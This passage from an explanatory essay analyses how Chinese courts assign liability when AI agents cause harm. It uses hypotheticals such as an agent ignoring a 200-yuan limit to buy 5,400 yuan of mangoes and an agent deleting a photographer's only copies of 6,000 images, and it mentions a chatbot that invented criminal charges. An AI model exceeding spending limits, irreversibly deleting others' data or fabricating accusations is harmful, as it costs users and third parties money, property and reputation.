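The result is reasonable for a chatbot, because the user could check the answer on the university's website before relying on it. The second part of the test would work less well for an agent, because a warning that "AI can make mistakes" helps a user who is about to read an answer but not one whose agent has already made a payment.

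The ruling on the promise may also have limited reach. Suppose a hotel uses an agent on its website to handle complaints, and the agent offers a guest a 300 yuan refund. The hotel would have a weaker case than the chat company for treating the offer as meaningless, because it chose the agent to deal with customers on its behalf and the sum is believable.

Courts have sometimes ruled against providers. People's Court Daily, the court system's newspaper, mentions another case in which an AI system invented criminal charges and the court held the provider liable, but it gives no details. Copyright rulings have also differed. Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) found that some courts held providers liable regardless of what caused the infringement or how much control they had over the output, while others considered whether the provider was at fault. Chinese courts do not have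 to follow each other's decisions, which is one reason national guidance was useful.

### An agent that buys the wrong goods

Suppose a choir leader in Kunming asks her phone agent to buy 30 mangoes for no more than 200 yuan. It buys 30 crates for 5,400 yuan. Chinese consumers can return most online purchases within seven days, but not fresh food. The seller delivered what the agent ordered, so she asks the agent's provider to pay.

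The loss alone does not make the provider liable. She has to show that it failed to take proper care, and the answer depends largely on details that agents' settings and records can reveal:

| Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| She set a limit of 200 yuan in the app, and the software ignored it | The provider was probably at fault |
| She wrote the limit in her message, but the app had no setting to enforce it | The provider may have left out an obvious safeguard |
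| Sixty customers had already reported confusion between single items and crates | The provider could foresee the mistake and should have acted |
| The app displayed "30 crates, 5,400 yuan", and she approved it | She could have prevented the loss |
| She had switched off payment approval after a clear warning | She knowingly accepted more risk, though not necessarily a broken spending limit |

The same facts may support a claim under her contract with the provider. Article 3 deals with civil wrongs outside contract, so it does not govern that claim.

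Complying with standards would help the provider's case but not decide it. An outside test showing that the agent stops at its spending limit would be good evidence of care, but much weaker evidence if the provider changed the model a week later. Breaching voluntary guidance does not prove fault, though it may show that a precaution was well known and affordable.

The Hangzhou court's reference to common industry measures could let the whole industry keep the duty of care low by adopting few safeguards. If few agent companies offer an undo button or a delay before large payments, a provider can argue that leaving them out was normal. Article 3 allows a stricter approach, because judges may consider what was technically possible as well as what companies usually do.

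Everyone may also have been careful. The provider may have tested the agent and enforced its limits, and the choir leader may have used sensible settings, but a rare combination of words on the seller's page caused an error nobody could have expected. Under ordinary fault liability, the choir leader would then bear the cost of 30 crates of mangoes.

### An agent that deletes a stranger's files

The case is harder when the victim never chose to use an agent. Suppose a wedding planner in Qingdao tells an agent to clear old files from a cloud folder shared with a photographer, and the agent deletes the only copies of 6,000 photographs. The photographer has to refund several couples and loses 80,000 yuan.

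The photographer could sue both the planner and the agent's provider. The planner might be at fault for giving the agent access to someone else's files, using a vague instruction or failing to keep a backup. The provider might be at fault if the agent could permanently delete shared files without confirmation. A warning in the planner's app makes it easier to prove that the planner could foresee the danger, but it does not show that the photographer accepted any risk, because the photographer never saw it.

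If the planner and the provider separately contributed to the loss and were both at fault, a court would normally divide it according to their shares of responsibility under Article 1172 of the Civil Code. A court that put 70% of the responsibility on the planner would order the planner to pay 56,000 yuan and the provider 24,000. If it could not determine the shares, each would pay 40,000. The photographer might also recover less for having kept no second copy.

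Logs would be the best evidence of whether the planner ordered the agent to delete everything before June or the agent chose the date itself. The planner has the instructions and permission settings, but the provider may have the only record of the agent's plan and tool calls.

The opinion lets courts collect or preserve such evidence when a party cannot get it, and ask technical investigators to explain it. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data, the court may accept the other side's claim that the data would hurt the company's case.

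This inference is powerful against a company that hides its records but much less useful against one that never made any, since it has nothing to hand over. A court could treat the lack of records as a sign of carelessness, but the photographer would have a stronger argument if a binding rule required agents to log their plans and tool calls. The network logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires may not include plans or tool calls.

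If the agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, the wedding guests might have an easier case than the photographer. They could claim for misuse of their personal information, and a company responsible for handling it would have to prove that it was not at fault. In a claim by the photographer over the same mistake, the burden of proof could fall on the photographer.

Under Article 7 of the opinion, a person whose reputation or privacy is damaged by AI output can notify the provider with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly stop generating the content, it is liable for the resulting harm. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained that providers cannot predict, review and intercept every output.

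Notifying the provider works well when a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation, but it comes too late when an agent has already deleted someone's photographs. Providers also may not always be allowed to wait for notice before acting. According to People's Court Daily, the court's judicial committee said judges could still hold providers liable under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers internet companies that knew or should have known of an infringement and did nothing.

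Under the opinion, a court may find that a developer is not liable if it supplied open-source code free of charge and publicly explained the code's functions and safety risks. People's Court Daily's summary places this rule in the part on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether OpenClaw's developers could rely on it in a dispute over deleted files. They could still argue that they had taken reasonable care and had no control over the user's permissions.

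### When the agent controls a machine

AI products in physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under a stricter rule. Sun explains that they fall under product liability because they can directly injure people or damage property. The victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts judge whether an AI product was defective partly by its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had.

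The liability rule depends on how the harm occurs, even if the programming error is identical. If a warehouse robot controlled by an AI model drops a crate on a worker, the worker could claim against the manufacturer for a defect. If the same model instead ordered the wrong crates through a purchasing app, the ordinary fault rule would apply.

An agent phone falls between the two. It is a physical product, but a wrong payment comes from its software and injures nobody. Sun's reasoning suggests that fault is the better test for the payment. If the agent overheated the battery and started a fire, product liability would be the natural rule.

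Cars with driver assistance already show that a strict rule for products does not excuse the person in charge. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case in February 2026 in which a driver remained responsible even after leaving the driver's seat with the system switched on. Shen Weixing, of Tsinghua University, told CCTV News that people and machines "share" responsibility under the September opinion. In practice, the driver pays for harm caused by careless driving, and the manufacturer or seller pays for the part caused by the product.

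The supplier's share of liability may not do much to protect deployers of other agents. A hospital that lets an agent control its medicine store is in much the same position as the driver, because it can decide when to switch the agent on and who watches it.

### What the authorities have punished

Civil liability compensates a victim, while regulators' sanctions punish a company or stop its service. The Chinese actions below include criminal and administrative cases, but they mostly concern content, labels and data:

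| Reason | Authority | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abuses of AI applications | CAC, first phase of a national campaign | Action against over 14,000 AI products; over 6 million illegal items removed |
| Abuses of AI applications | Beijing authorities | Action against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps |
| False AI content without a label | CAC and local offices | A crackdown on accounts and posts that spread it |
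| Unfair competition involving AI | National market regulator | Five cases published as examples |
| Pornographic content | Criminal courts | A provider sentenced; appeal heard in January 2026 |
| Excessive data collection | CAC | A fine for a Beijing app |
| A companion app, EchoMe | Hangzhou officials | Removal from app stores |

The national campaign figures come from the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. The February issue lists the labelling crackdown and the competition cases, and the January issue describes the criminal case as the first of its kind in China.

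None of these entries describes a penalty for something an agent did with its user's permissions, such as making a wrong payment or deleting a file. The 14,000 products may include agents, but the total doesn't show how many or what they did. In the two best-known Chinese warnings about agents, over OpenClaw and Claude Code, officials told users to protect themselves and announced no fines.

Enforcement focuses on content because of how the rules are written. An inspector can see that a label is missing from a screen and check that against a specific duty. If an agent mistakenly bought 30 crates of mangoes, the inspector would need a complaint or the company's records to find out, and would then have to identify a rule that the purchase broke. Most such errors are also far too small to trigger an incident report.

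Sanctions could still help victims indirectly. If a regulator found that a provider had ignored repeated reports of wrong payments, the choir leader could use that finding to show fault. The fine would go to the state, so she would have to bring her own claim.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

For many people, proving fault may cost more than the harm did. The Kunming choir leader lost 5,400 yuan, and a technical expert could easily charge more than that to examine the agent. She knows that 30 crates of mangoes are outside her door, but unlike the company, she doesn't know how the agent works, what the company tested or how many other customers complained.

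Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in Guangming Daily that before the opinion, victims had often struggled to enforce their rights, and that its standard for finding fault still needed to become easier to apply. Sun also warned that victims would be unable to enforce their rights if courts kept to the traditional rules of evidence, because providers hold the training logs and operating records.

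Strict liability would solve much of this problem. A provider that had to pay for every wrong purchase could spread the cost over millions of customers through slightly higher prices or insurance. It would also have a reason to prevent errors that no court could yet call careless. Opponents usually reply that the cost could keep useful services from appearing. Shen defends the fault rule for this reason, and Beijing News argued in a commentary that uniform strict liability would crush small developers and open-source communities before it hurt large companies.

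That reply is convincing for chatbots, which can produce too many different sentences to check them all. It is weaker for agents, because far fewer actions are seriously harmful. A provider cannot foresee every misunderstanding, but even a small company could afford to require approval before any payment above 500 yuan or to keep deleted files for 30 days.

Presumed fault would be a fair compromise for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. The provider would be liable unless it could show that it had set sensible limits, recorded the agent's actions and fixed known faults. The choir leader would have to prove only that the agent had caused her loss. Providers would have a strong reason to keep good logs, and a careful company would not have to pay for a freak accident.

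Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would keep ordinary fault-based liability but combine transparency duties with rules that make companies disclose evidence. Wu argues that a provider should not automatically escape liability, or have it reduced, when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. Wu would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, although open release can make misuse easier.

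Wu's approach is closer to current law, and courts can already apply part of it by ordering companies to produce records. Presumed fault for agents would require legislation, and the national AI law now in preparation could introduce it. Until then, a victim who cannot show what the provider did wrong will usually lose.
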